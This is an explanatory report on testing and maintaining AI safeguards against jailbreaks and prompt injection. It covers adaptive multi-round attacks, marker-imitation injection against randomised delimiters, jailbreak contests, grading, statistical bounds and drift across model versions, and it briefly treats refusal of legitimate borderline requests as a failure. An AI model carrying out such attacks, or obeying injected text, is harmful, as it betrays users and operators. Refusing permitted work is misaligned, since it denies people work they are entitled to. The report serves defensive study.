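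Knight and Leveson concluded that multi-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless. They warned that other kinds of program might give different results. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't establish independence for software that lives depend on, because the required failure rates are too low.

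In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, whereas 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Most of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake, and programs shared failures even when they were written in different languages or by models from different companies.

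Voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 cases on average, while a group of three that decided by majority failed on 131. But more than half of all individual failures came from one bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Voting removed that program's unusual errors but did little about the shared mistake, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 cases. These results are more encouraging for engineers worried about random accidents than for an operator whose attackers look for shared mistakes.

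Language models also tend to give the same wrong answers to ordinary questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
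| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company made more similar errors, but buying from different companies doesn't guarantee variety. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models also made more similar errors, so the problem may grow as models improve.

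Kim and colleagues did not study attacks, and models may differ more in how they respond to them. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), which gave attackers a limited number of queries, one automated attack succeeded 44% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4 and 9% against GPT-4o. Another succeeded 1% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4 and 34% against GPT-4o. Someone who knew only one of these attacks would have done much better against one model than the other, though both models are now old.

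An operator can measure how much two filters' misses overlap by collecting the attacks that the first filter misses and checking how many the second catches. The filter with the lowest overall miss rate may not be the best one to add. Suppose the first filter misses 10% of attacks. If a second filter misses only 8%, but all of those are attacks the first also misses, the joint miss rate is 8%. If the second filter instead misses 20% overall but catches four-fifths of what the first misses, the joint rate is 2%. Filters of different kinds are more likely to catch each other's misses. A learned classifier and a payment rule written in ordinary code are unlikely to fail on the same request, whereas two classifiers trained on the same public collection of jailbreaks probably will.

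### Changing the checks over time

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) shows that a fixed filter can miss new kinds of attack. LlamaGuard-8B, a safety classifier, blocked 72 of 100 plainly worded unsafe requests, but did much worse when the researchers disguised the requests in three ways its training had not covered. Some defences therefore update themselves. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes one that turns the jailbreaks it observes into written safety rules, which guide the model without retraining.

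The operator can also change safeguards on a schedule, without first seeing an attack. Suppose attackers need five days to find a way past each new version of a safeguard. If the operator changes the version every 30 days, each attack works for 25 days, or 83% of the time. If the operator changes it every week, each attack works for two days out of seven, or 29% of the time. This assumes that each change breaks the old attack and that attackers don't get faster with practice. More frequent changes also give the operator less time to test each version.

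Operators may find it hard to change a system that other people have built on. Internet engineers have a partial solution called GREASE, which Benjamin (2020) describes in *Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility*. When a browser opens an encrypted connection, it lists the options it supports, and the server should ignore any that it doesn't recognise. Some servers reject the whole connection instead. Nobody notices this fault while browsers list only familiar options, so it spreads. When engineers later introduce a new option, it fails on too many servers to be usable.

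With GREASE, the browser adds meaningless values, chosen at random from a reserved set, to its list. A correct server ignores them, but a faulty one fails immediately, while the fault is still rare and easy to fix.

An AI operator could use the same idea with the developers who build on its model. Suppose a developer's software detects refusals by looking for one exact sentence. When the operator rewords its refusals, the software breaks, and the operator comes under pressure to restore the old wording. If the wording had varied from the start, the developer would have noticed the problem early and used a status code instead, and the operator would be free to change its safeguards later.

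GREASE exposes careless programming but does not defend against attackers, because its reserved values are public and a hostile server could recognise them and treat them specially. The values also have no effect on the connection that follows, whereas changing a few words in a model's instructions can change its answers.

Benjamin also recommends limiting the randomness. If a browser changed the position of its random values on every connection, a faulty server might fail once and then succeed on an automatic retry, which would hide the fault. Keeping the positions the same for a period, such as one software release, makes such faults easier to notice. An AI operator has a different reason to keep its random choices fixed for a while, because doing so makes an attacker's retries useless.

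### Tests on language models

Few published tests from 2025 or 2026 have tried a randomised or rotating defence for a language model against an attacker who adapts to it. The closest evidence is on a prompt injection defence that marks where the user's text begins and ends. Attackers who know the markers can imitate them to make planted text look like the operator's instructions. Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025) therefore pick the markers at random from a pool for each request in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*.

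Suppose the pool contains *n* pairs of markers, and an attack that guesses the wrong pair still works with probability *s*. If a correct guess always works, an attacker who knows the pool succeeds on a single attempt with probability

1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*s*.

With 100 pairs and *s* = 5%, an attempt's chance of success is 5.95%. Making the pool ten times larger lowers it only to about 5.1%, because most of the remaining risk comes from attacks that work without a correct guess. Retries are a bigger problem, since someone who can make 50 independent attempts at 5.95% each has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who plants text in an email may have no easy way to retry or see what happened, so this defence is better suited to such attacks than to attacks on a public chatbot.

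Wang and colleagues tested the defence on a fixed set of 1,200 attack samples. The attacks' success rate ranged from 1.8% on GPT-3.5 to 8.2% on Llama 3. But Dorzhiev and Liu (*Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, 2026) later tested a newer attack on a version of Llama 3 with the pool defence in place. It succeeded in 88 of 100 attempts.

Dorzhiev and Liu then replaced the pool with new markers for every request, so that a leaked pair would be useless afterwards. This cut the newer attack's success rate from 88% to 38%. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash the rate fell only from 45% to 38%, which could be due to chance. The defence seems to do users little harm, because a model rated answers to 100 ordinary requests as highly with the new markers as with no defence. However, Dorzhiev and Liu also used a fixed list of attacks, and a defence that lets 38% of attempts succeed would not stop anyone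 who could try a few times.

The survey *Guardians and Offenders* (2025) reports a much better result from 2023, when Chen and colleagues cut attack success from 37.5% to 0% by choosing at random among several language models. It would be unwise to expect the same from current models under persistent attack, because a patient attacker can wait for the weakest model to be chosen and better models seem to share more of their errors.

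### The cost of inconsistent answers

Variation can make a system frustrating to use. A nurse may get an answer on Monday and a refusal to the same question on Tuesday, and a developer may be unable to reproduce a customer's complaint. Someone who appeals against a refusal may learn that a colleague asked the same question and got an answer.

Choosing the filter at random once per account, rather than for each message, reduces some of these problems but concentrates the harm. Suppose a strict filter wrongly blocks 30% of a security trainer's messages, a lenient one blocks none, and the operator assigns the strict filter a third of the time. If the filter is chosen for each message, 65% of the trainers' ten-message sessions will include at least one block, compared with about 32% if it is chosen once per account. But all the blocks will then fall on the same third of trainers, who will be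 blocked at least once in 97% of their sessions and can no longer get through by resending the message. Choosing again each month would share the burden more fairly, but it would also give attackers repeated chances to get the lenient filter.

There is little direct evidence of how much inconsistency bothers people who use AI systems. Xu and colleagues note that evaluations of jailbreaks and defences tend to overlook whether results are stable across runs. The closest evidence comes from PROTECT, the Coast Guard's patrol-scheduling program. One user noticed that no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. in a 60-day test, and asked whether the program was broken. If the program picked one of 24 hours uniformly at random each day, about two hours would go unused by chance. An and colleagues had to prepare a briefing on probability for people who worked with the system every day. Chatbot users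 would get no such briefing, and many would probably take random variation for a fault or for unfair treatment.

An operator can avoid much of this drawback by varying things that users don't see. For example, it can randomly choose which sessions get a second, slower check while applying the same rules to everyone about what the system will answer. If the second check is accurate, a harmless question will get an answer either way, though sometimes a few seconds later.

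## Testing with attackers who adapt

The easiest way for an operator to test its safeguards is to run a list of known attacks and count how many succeed. This usually makes the safeguards look stronger than they are, because their developers have often seen that list, or a similar one, and adjusted them until those attacks failed. The operator therefore learns little about attacks that nobody has written yet.

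*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. A longer list of attacks doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training on more attacks left some agents easier to hijack, and warns that a big collection may contain the same attack many times.

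### What attackers gain from several attempts

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measures how much an attacker gains from seeing the defender's replies. In each of its 21 scenarios, a model does a job and the attacker controls part of what the model reads. In one, the model rates suppliers' security, and the attacker writes one supplier's answer to a questionnaire. The attacker wins if the model scores that supplier at least 70.

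Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender. Every pairing fought five battles in each scenario, for a total of 945, and each battle lasted up to 15 rounds. After a failed round, the attacking model received the defender's reply and wrote a new attack. The defender started each round with no memory of earlier rounds, as a chatbot does when a user opens a new chat. The table shows the share of battles that attackers won within a given number of rounds.

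| Rounds allowed | Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A developer who counted only first attempts would have seen almost no failures. The rates were still rising at round 15, where the researchers stopped to limit computing costs. (In an earlier abstract for the conference ICML, Jain and colleagues gave slightly higher figures for 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%.)

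Extra attempts would have raised the rates even if the attackers had learned nothing. If every attempt had independently succeeded at the average first-round rate of 0.3%, attackers would have won about 4.7% of battles within 15 rounds, but they won 11.4%. In a separate experiment on three scenarios, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 battles, while attackers that couldn't won none of 36 with the same number of attempts. The samples are small, and the true rate for attackers without that history could be almost 10%, but chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

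Memory also helps the defender. With the same attacker instructions, attackers won 31 of 54 battles against defenders without memory of earlier rounds and 17 of 54 against defenders with it. An operator can count suspicious attempts across an account's chats, even though it can't stop users from opening new ones.

The researchers also tested whether attacks carry over between models. They saved the attack sequences from 62 successful battles and replayed each one three times against each of the three models. The sequences worked in 67% of trials against the model they had originally beaten, but in only 12% against the others. A developer who tested Opus 4.6 using only the sequences that beat the other two models would have seen 4 successes in 150 trials, or 2.7%, whereas the sequences developed against Opus itself worked 44% of the time. Attacks sometimes carry over better than this. Zou's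 *Current State of AI Agent Security* reports that 15% to 50% of attacks from a public contest transfer between models.

Success also depended on which model attacked. As the attacker, GPT-5.4 won only 3 of its 105 battles against Opus 4.6, while Opus won 15 of 105 against itself. Using all three attackers uncovered 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as using the best one alone, though it took three times as many battles.

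Models with similar average results can have opposite weaknesses. In a larger repeat of some scenarios, Opus 4.6 leaked a previous user's secret in 30 of 60 battles and Gemini in 3. But Gemini accepted a weak research paper because of forged reviewer scores in 26 of 60 battles, while Opus never did. Jain and colleagues then told the models to distrust later text that contradicts the main document. Across six scenarios, this cut the attackers' success rate from 41% to 26%. The instruction stopped all successful attacks in the two scenarios that relied on false authority but made no difference to the leaks, so an operator needs results for each kind of failure to know what to fix.

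These experiments are limited because developers have since released newer models, the defenders could not use real tools, and the attacking models sometimes refused to attack. The scoring was also uncertain. When the researchers searched each full answer for forbidden text, the number of successful attacks rose from 108 to 152. In one scenario it rose from none to 24 of 45, although some of the extra cases only repeated text the attacker had supplied.

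### Planning and scoring a test

The operator should begin by writing a test plan that states what testers know and what resources they may use. Nasr and colleagues distinguish between attackers who can inspect a model's internals, those who can see the probabilities behind its answers, and those who see only the answers, as most users of a hosted chatbot do. Kerckhoffs' principle suggests also telling testers how the safeguards work, since real attackers may find out. The plan should limit attempts, working hours and money, and specify whether a tester who triggers too many flags loses the account, as a real user would.

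Testing works best with both people and automated testers. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a FAR.AI study, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built jailbreaks by combining 67 known techniques. They picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or cyberattacks. Of these, 63 of the random combinations and 385 of the tester's were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 18 and 231 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither method found a universal jailbreak against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

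The expert's jailbreaks worked best in the same fields as the random ones. A low-effort automated search can therefore show where a system is weak, but it may greatly understate how weak. People can also try approaches that an attacking model would refuse to try.

Graders should judge the request separately from the answer. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how testers at Scale AI do this. They rate the request before reading the answer, because the same request can look innocent next to a harmless answer and malicious next to a dangerous one. They then rate how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm. If a model writes a working tool that scans for security weaknesses, they call the failure medium-severity if the request concerned the user's own software, but critical if it identified a specific target. They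 score the whole conversation, since an attacker can split a dangerous job into harmless-looking pieces.

The test should also include legitimate borderline requests and count refusing one as a failure. Scale AI's testers write requests on the same topic at four levels of risk and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. The operator should run the borderline requests on exactly the same version of the system that faced the attacks. Otherwise the system could pass the security test with strict settings and the usefulness test with lenient ones.

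Jain and colleagues ran a contest that shows why both measurements matter. Teams built defences around the same small open model. Among teams whose software ran reliably, attackers won between 8.5% and 32.2% of battles, and a team's security was almost uncorrelated with its success on ordinary tasks. The team with the 8.5% rate completed 97.8% of ordinary tasks on the first try, while attackers won 18.3% of battles against another team, which completed only 70.8%. Because these tasks were ordinary rather than borderline, the results probably understate how much the defences hinder legitimate users.

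The operator should set the release threshold before anyone sees the test results, while there is less pressure to relax it to meet a launch date. For example, the operator could require that no more than 1% of testers succeed within ten hours and that the system refuse no more than 2% of borderline requests.

The threshold has to allow for mistakes in grading. Timm and colleagues compared their automated grader with human judgements of 600 responses. The grader wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. If it missed successes at the same rate for every jailbreak, one that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% on average, below the 75% threshold. Some dangerous jailbreaks may therefore be missing from the study's totals.

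### What a clean result proves

Suppose every attack in a test fails. If each trial succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

If no attack succeeds in 300 trials, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%. If one succeeds, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6%.

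The definition of a trial matters because persistent attackers succeed far more often than single attempts do. To show that at most 1% of *attackers* succeed, the operator needs to see 300 complete attacks fail, each using the full budget of time and attempts. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Opus 4.6 resisted all 315 first attempts, which puts the upper bound on their success rate at 0.95%. With further attempts, the same attackers won 7.9% of those battles.

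Trials also have to be independent, and 300 rewordings of one attack are not. Timm and colleagues measure how far two jailbreaks overlap by the share of techniques they have in common, and use this to discount near-duplicates. If *n* equally weighted attacks have an average overlap of ρ, their formula gives an effective number of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

With 300 attacks and an average overlap of only 0.1, the effective number of independent attacks is about 10, and ten clean trials allow a success rate of up to 26%. This calculation is rough because the researchers use the formula for successful jailbreaks rather than clean trials, and attacks that share techniques don't always fail together. But a large test can clearly contain much less information than its size suggests.

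Repeating a test until the system passes also invalidates the bound. A system with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. If its developer makes ten useless repairs and runs a new test after each, the chance of at least one pass is about 40%. The operator should therefore report every run, including the failed ones.

Even a correct bound covers only attackers like those in the sample. FAR.AI's researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 among the 1,000 random combinations they tried, so at most about 3 in 1,000 such combinations are likely to be universal. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 333 on average, which the researchers estimate would cost more than $14,000. That estimate doesn't apply to an adaptive attacker, because the researchers left out attacks that learn from the model's replies, which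 were too expensive to run at that scale. They note that such attacks can be especially effective against the strongest models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes the ranking as a minimum check that doesn't establish that a model is secure.

### Public contests and prize money

Public contests attract a wider range of attackers than a company can easily hire. Gray Swan, a company that tests models for AI developers, has run them since 2024. It relaunched its platform on 20 October 2026 with its largest contest yet (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes for hijacking AI agents through material the agents read. Contestants worked in simulated environments, and Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios weekly until 2 November.

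A contest's success rate can be very different when measured per attempt than when measured per participant. For a contest held from 16 to 27 November, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 157,308 successes in 5.7 million attempts (2.8%), but 1,179 of the 4,508 participants (26%) succeeded at least once. Those 1,179 people averaged 133 successes each, so many of the successes were probably variations on attacks that had already worked.

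When someone wins a prize, the operator learns that an attack is possible and that the reward was enough to motivate at least one capable person. An unclaimed prize is much weaker evidence that no attack exists, because people who could have won it may have had better-paid work or known that a criminal would pay more for their method.

Prize money in a red-teaming contest doesn't measure what an attack costs. Croft's *Agent Red-Teaming* reports 1.8 million attempts, 62,000 successes and $171,000 in prizes for a Gray Swan contest in 2025. On average, each success took 29 attempts and the sponsors paid about $2.76 for it. That average includes repeated successes by skilled people, so it isn't what a newcomer would have to spend to succeed for the first time. Some contestants also compete for reputation or a chance at paid work, so the prizes don't cover the full value of their time.

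Contest rules influence what people look for. Gray Swan has paid $300 bonuses to the first person to make a given model fail at every task in a round, which rewards speed and breadth. A thief needs only one success against one victim, but has to avoid being noticed and may risk prosecution. Organisers can also require attackers to avoid notice. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 participants tried to hijack agents without the user noticing. They launched more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and no model resisted them all. Prizes can also reward people for finding excessive caution. In one contest, Gray Swan set aside $10,000 for people who found legitimate requests that models refused.

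Changes in who takes part make it harder to compare contests over time. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to test the leading models, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. A fall in the attackers' success rate from one year to the next could mean that the models improved or that the best testers left.

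Contests can also add to the problem they are meant to solve, which is testing against fixed lists of attacks. Organisers sometimes publish the attacks they collect, as with *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a dataset from a contest built around adaptive attackers. Other researchers can learn from such a dataset, but it becomes another fixed list once developers build defences with it in mind.

### Comparing safeguards across developers

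*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, points out that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. Public comparisons use different units:

| Tester | Measure | Strongest result | Weakest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI, July 2026 | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak | Over $14,000 (Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) | $58 (Grok 4.5) |
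| Gray Swan, November 2026 | Successes per attempt in a contest | 0.3% (GPT-6.1 Terra) | 11.4% (Nemotron 3.5 Super VL) |
| Scale AI, September 2026 | Harmful answers to 1,849 fixed prompts about cyberattacks | Under 1% (two closed models) | 44% (an open-weight model) |

Nobody can convert one of these measures into another. Scale AI's measure is a fixed list. None of them counts refusals of legitimate requests, although Scale Labs' *Fortress* benchmark is designed to measure both these refusals and resistance to misuse. Gray Swan and Scale AI sell testing to AI developers, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

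Still, all three found large gaps between models. These gaps matter most for jailbreaks, because a user whom one model refuses can try a weaker one. Improving an already strong safeguard may therefore do little to reduce total misuse. With prompt injection, the victim has usually chosen the model, so a stronger model protects its own users even if others remain weak.

### Testers with unlimited budgets

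Some people object to tests with unlimited resources because real attackers run out of time, money and accounts. They add that if every defence eventually fails, the results can't be used to distinguish good defences from bad ones. Deep and colleagues attacked five model-based defences. A tester with no limit would call all five broken, but an attacker who gave up after 100 rounds would have beaten only three.

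Nasr and colleagues reply that they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how hard it is to break. They accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it takes too many resources, as with encryption. But breaking good encryption takes more computing power than anyone has, and they don't think a defence deserves the same confidence if rented processors can defeat it in a day. This is a good answer to a developer who claims that a defence is robust, but it is less helpful to an operator choosing between two imperfect defences.

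An operator can partly answer the objection by reporting how much effort a successful attack takes. It can publish success rates for several levels of effort rather than a single rate, as Jain and colleagues did for different numbers of rounds, or estimate the cost of a working attack, as FAR.AI did. It can then compare that cost with what an attacker stands to gain.

FAR.AI's cost estimates cover only the fees for using the model, and assume that the attacker already has the software. They leave out wages and the cost of replacing banned accounts, so the first attacker may pay more. An expert may pay less in fees, because 46% of the expert's combinations were universal against Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 1.8% of the random ones. The estimates also don't apply to someone who copies a published jailbreak.

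The right testing budget also depends on the attacker. A cost of $14,000 would stop most hobbyists but is small for a government or a reseller that can run 20,000 accounts. If a single successful attack could contribute to mass deaths, an operator has good reason to give its testers far more than an ordinary criminal could spend.

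## Deciding when to validate again

A test result shows how one version of a system held up against the attackers who tried to break it at the time. Both change after release, so the operator has to decide how often it is worth repeating the tests (revalidation). Researchers have paid little attention to this question. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorted 262 papers on validating AI agents and related systems by their main concern, placing 105 under behaviour and only 14 under whether a result stays valid over time.

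### How malware detectors decay

The longest record comes from malware detection, where researchers have large collections of dated software and can test one year's detector on the next year's malware. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) used 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. It scored detectors by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector finds most of the malware and most of its alarms are correct.

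Earlier studies often mixed apps from all years before splitting them into training and test sets, so a malware detector could learn from malware newer than the apps it was tested on. Under those conditions, the detectors DREBIN and MaMaDroid scored 0.91 and 0.83. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained them on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years, their scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. DREBIN beat a deep-learning detector for the first few months, but the deep-learning detector did better over the full two years, scoring 0.64. An operator that can't update a safeguard should therefore not choose it by its release-day score alone.

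Updates slowed the decay, and small ones gave much of the benefit. Each month, the researchers picked the apps DREBIN classified with the least confidence, added the correct labels and retrained it.

| Share of new apps labelled each month | Labels over two years | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.71 |
| 5% | 3,589 | 0.78 |
| 25% | 17,989 | 0.82 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.82 |

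The first 709 labels produced more than half of the possible improvement. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label about 80 apps a day. At that rate, 709 labels would take nine days, while labelling everything would take 900 days, longer than the two-year study period.

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended the study to 259,230 apps over five years and added malicious Windows programs and PDF files. They again found that detectors need regular retraining, but performance decayed less for Windows and PDF malware than for Android malware. An operator therefore has to measure its own decay rate rather than take one from another field.

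The scores in these studies mix two kinds of change, since malware authors were partly trying to escape detection and partly just writing new software. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested deliberate evasion directly by training a program to disguise malware with pieces of code from harmless apps. They gave it up to twenty tries per sample against seven detectors. It succeeded with 70% of malware from the year of the detectors' training data, 79% from one year later, 89% from two years later and 95% from three years later. Every detector had recognised all the samples before they were disguised.

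McFadden and colleagues then hardened the detectors by retraining them on successful disguises for 15 rounds. In one experiment, they used only half of the code pieces for this training. When the attacker had the same half, 8.7% of its attacks succeeded. As the researchers gradually gave it the other half, the rate rose to 91.3%. The detectors had not changed and no time had passed, so an operator could not have learned from the calendar alone that its earlier result no longer held. This attacker had full access to the detectors, which makes the test harsher than most real attacks.

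Routine updates can also undo a defence. The next comparison covers three years and uses the average F1 score. The attacker again had full access.

| Treatment of the detectors | Average F1 | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened once, never updated | 0.30 | 0.1% |
| Hardened once, then ordinary monthly updates | 0.48 | 19.4% |
| Hardened once, then monthly updates that include new disguised malware | 0.49 | 0.6% |

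A team that checked only accuracy after each ordinary update would have seen an improvement. The 0.6% figure is probably too optimistic, because the attacker learned its method at the start and never adapted to the updates.

### How language models change

Jailbreak detectors seem to decay in a similar way. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, a detector trained on one month of data from 2023 and never updated went from missing 0.2% of jailbreaks to missing 5.5% over nine months. Weekly retraining cut misses from 4% to 0.3%, with 0.1% of harmless prompts wrongly flagged. The detector labelled its own new training data, so nobody had to label any by hand after the first month. This works only if jailbreaks change gradually, and the paper assumes that attackers do not know about the detector or adapt to it. Decay could be much faster against attackers who do.

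The main model can change too, sometimes without the knowledge of the developers who build on it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compares the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 became safer. When harmful questions were placed inside a popular jailbreak, it answered 78% of them in March and 31% in June. GPT-3.5 barely changed on the same test (from 100% to 96%), and it answered a slightly larger share of sensitive questions when asked directly. GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number is prime fell from 84% to 51%.

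Many readers took the arithmetic result to mean that GPT-4 had become less able. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that the first version of the paper had tested only prime numbers. The March model almost always guessed "prime" and the June model almost always guessed "not prime", so a change in the default guess looked like a collapse in ability. Chen and colleagues later added 500 numbers that aren't prime and still found the fall to 51%. The critics had also tried such numbers and found both versions equally bad. The results probably differ because the critics left out numbers with small factors, while Chen and colleagues kept them, and some of these, such as even numbers, are easy to recognize as not prime.

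The critics are right to distinguish ability from behaviour, as another of the paper's tests illustrates. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10% because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. With the marks removed, the share of correct programs rose from 52% to 70%. But a safeguard is a behaviour, so if a model stops refusing a dangerous request, it makes no difference to the victim whether the model is still able to refuse.

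More recent measurements also show that a newer version can be easier to attack. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran two kinds of automated attack on three Anthropic models, using the same 7,826 harmful requests and the same five judges.

| Model | One-shot persuasion | Search that adapts to replies | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
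| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.00% | 8.52% | 5.76% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.42% | 5.02% | 2.72% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.63% | 8.75% | 8.19% |

An operator that relied on the earlier result when moving from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 would have expected about a third as many successful attacks as Franco found. Some of the increase may be because Franco replaced the model that wrote the attacks before testing Fable 5.1. The models also had different weak points. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded more often for technical requests such as writing software exploits, where the success rates for both Fable models were close to zero. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation.

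Averages can hide such changes. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared successive generations of models from several developers. For GPT models, attack success fell by 4% with text alone but rose by 18% when the input included images. A developer who repeated only the text tests would have reported an improvement and missed the increase with images.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, proposes a simple way to find such changes. Let *g*ₜ(*x*) be what version *t* of the system does with request *x*, such as answer it, refuse it or pass it to a person. The drift between two versions is the share of requests that they treat differently:

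*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)].

Two versions can each block 950 of 1,000 attacks even if the new one lets through 30 that the old one blocked and blocks 30 that the old one let through. The block rate is then unchanged, but *D* is 6%, and somebody should read those 60 cases. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern on a medical exam, where GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 4 points but 12% of its answers changed. *D* can't detect an answer that becomes more dangerous but still counts as an answer, so *RADE* pairs it with scores for content. *RADE* also recommends testing every update on a fixed set of requests, so that versions can be compared, and on a fresh set that the developers haven't seen.

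Some differences between test results are due to chance, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) requires that a drift measure show no difference between two samples from the same model. Chen and colleagues made this kind of check with GPT-3.5. Between March and June, 27% of its answers to an opinion survey changed, while two runs of the same version disagreed on 3% to 7%, so most of the change was not due to chance.

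### Who responds to whom

How often an operator updates its safeguards also affects how attackers plan. Zrnic and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. If the filter stays the same for months, the operator has in effect moved first, and spammers can try many wordings and keep the one that gets through best.

Suppose instead that the operator retrains the filter every few hours, while spammers revise their mail once a week. A wording that beats the current filter will then work for only a few hours. To do well, spammers must choose the wording that will earn the most clicks after the filter has reacted to it, which makes them the leader and the operator the follower. Zrnic and colleagues prove that if the gap in speed is large enough and both sides learn sensibly, play settles into a pattern where the slower side leads.

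If one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, the follower never does worse than it would as leader, because it sees the other side's choice before making its own. The result is more surprising when the two sides' interests partly overlap. In a logistic regression model where users who would otherwise fail can alter their data up to a limit, both sides do at least as well when the users lead as when they follow, and sometimes both do better.

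In a simplified version of their linear regression example, an operator predicts each person's outcome by multiplying a single feature by a weight. Everyone can inflate that feature by up to 2. If people inflate it by *m*, the most accurate weight is 1/(1 + *m*²), and the inflation raises each person's prediction by *m*/(1 + *m*²).

- When the operator leads, people inflate by the full 2 whatever positive weight it sets. The best it can do is a weight of 1/5, and each person gains 0.4.
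- When the users lead, they know that the operator will trust the feature less if they inflate it more. They do best at *m* = 1, where the weight is 1/2 and each person gains 0.5.

The operator's extra prediction error is 0.4 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. Everyone is better off in the second case because users inflate less. If users could inflate by at most 1, the order would make no difference.

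This result is a weak guide to real attackers. In the example, everyone inflates by the same amount, and the model has no constant term that would let the operator subtract the inflation. Zrnic and colleagues studied preferences only for linear and logistic models, and they assumed users act at a fixed pace that the operator can observe. If each side could choose its pace and both wanted to lead, both would slow down, perhaps until neither moved.

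Retraining quickly also gives users something new to manipulate, as happened with Tay and the ride-share pricing algorithm. A jailbreak detector that labels its own training data could be similarly vulnerable if attackers sent it traffic designed to change what it labels harmless. The operator can reduce this danger by testing every retrained version on a fixed set of attacks and legitimate requests before release, and keeping the old version if the new one does worse.

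A language model's safety training is often months behind the newest jailbreaks, according to *JailbreaksOverTime*, while developers can update a separate classifier every week. It makes sense to design the main model as the first mover, expecting attackers to have plenty of time to study it, and to use the classifier to respond to the attacks they find.

### Calculating an interval

Suppose a full test costs *C*, new ways past the safeguards ("breaks") appear at a rate of *h* a week, and each undetected break costs *D* a week. If the operator tests every *T* weeks, it spends *C*/*T* a week on testing. About *hT* breaks appear between tests, and each lasts *T*/2 weeks on average before the next test finds it, so they cost *hDT*²/2 per interval, or *hDT*/2 a week. The total weekly cost is therefore

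*C*/*T* + *hDT*/2.

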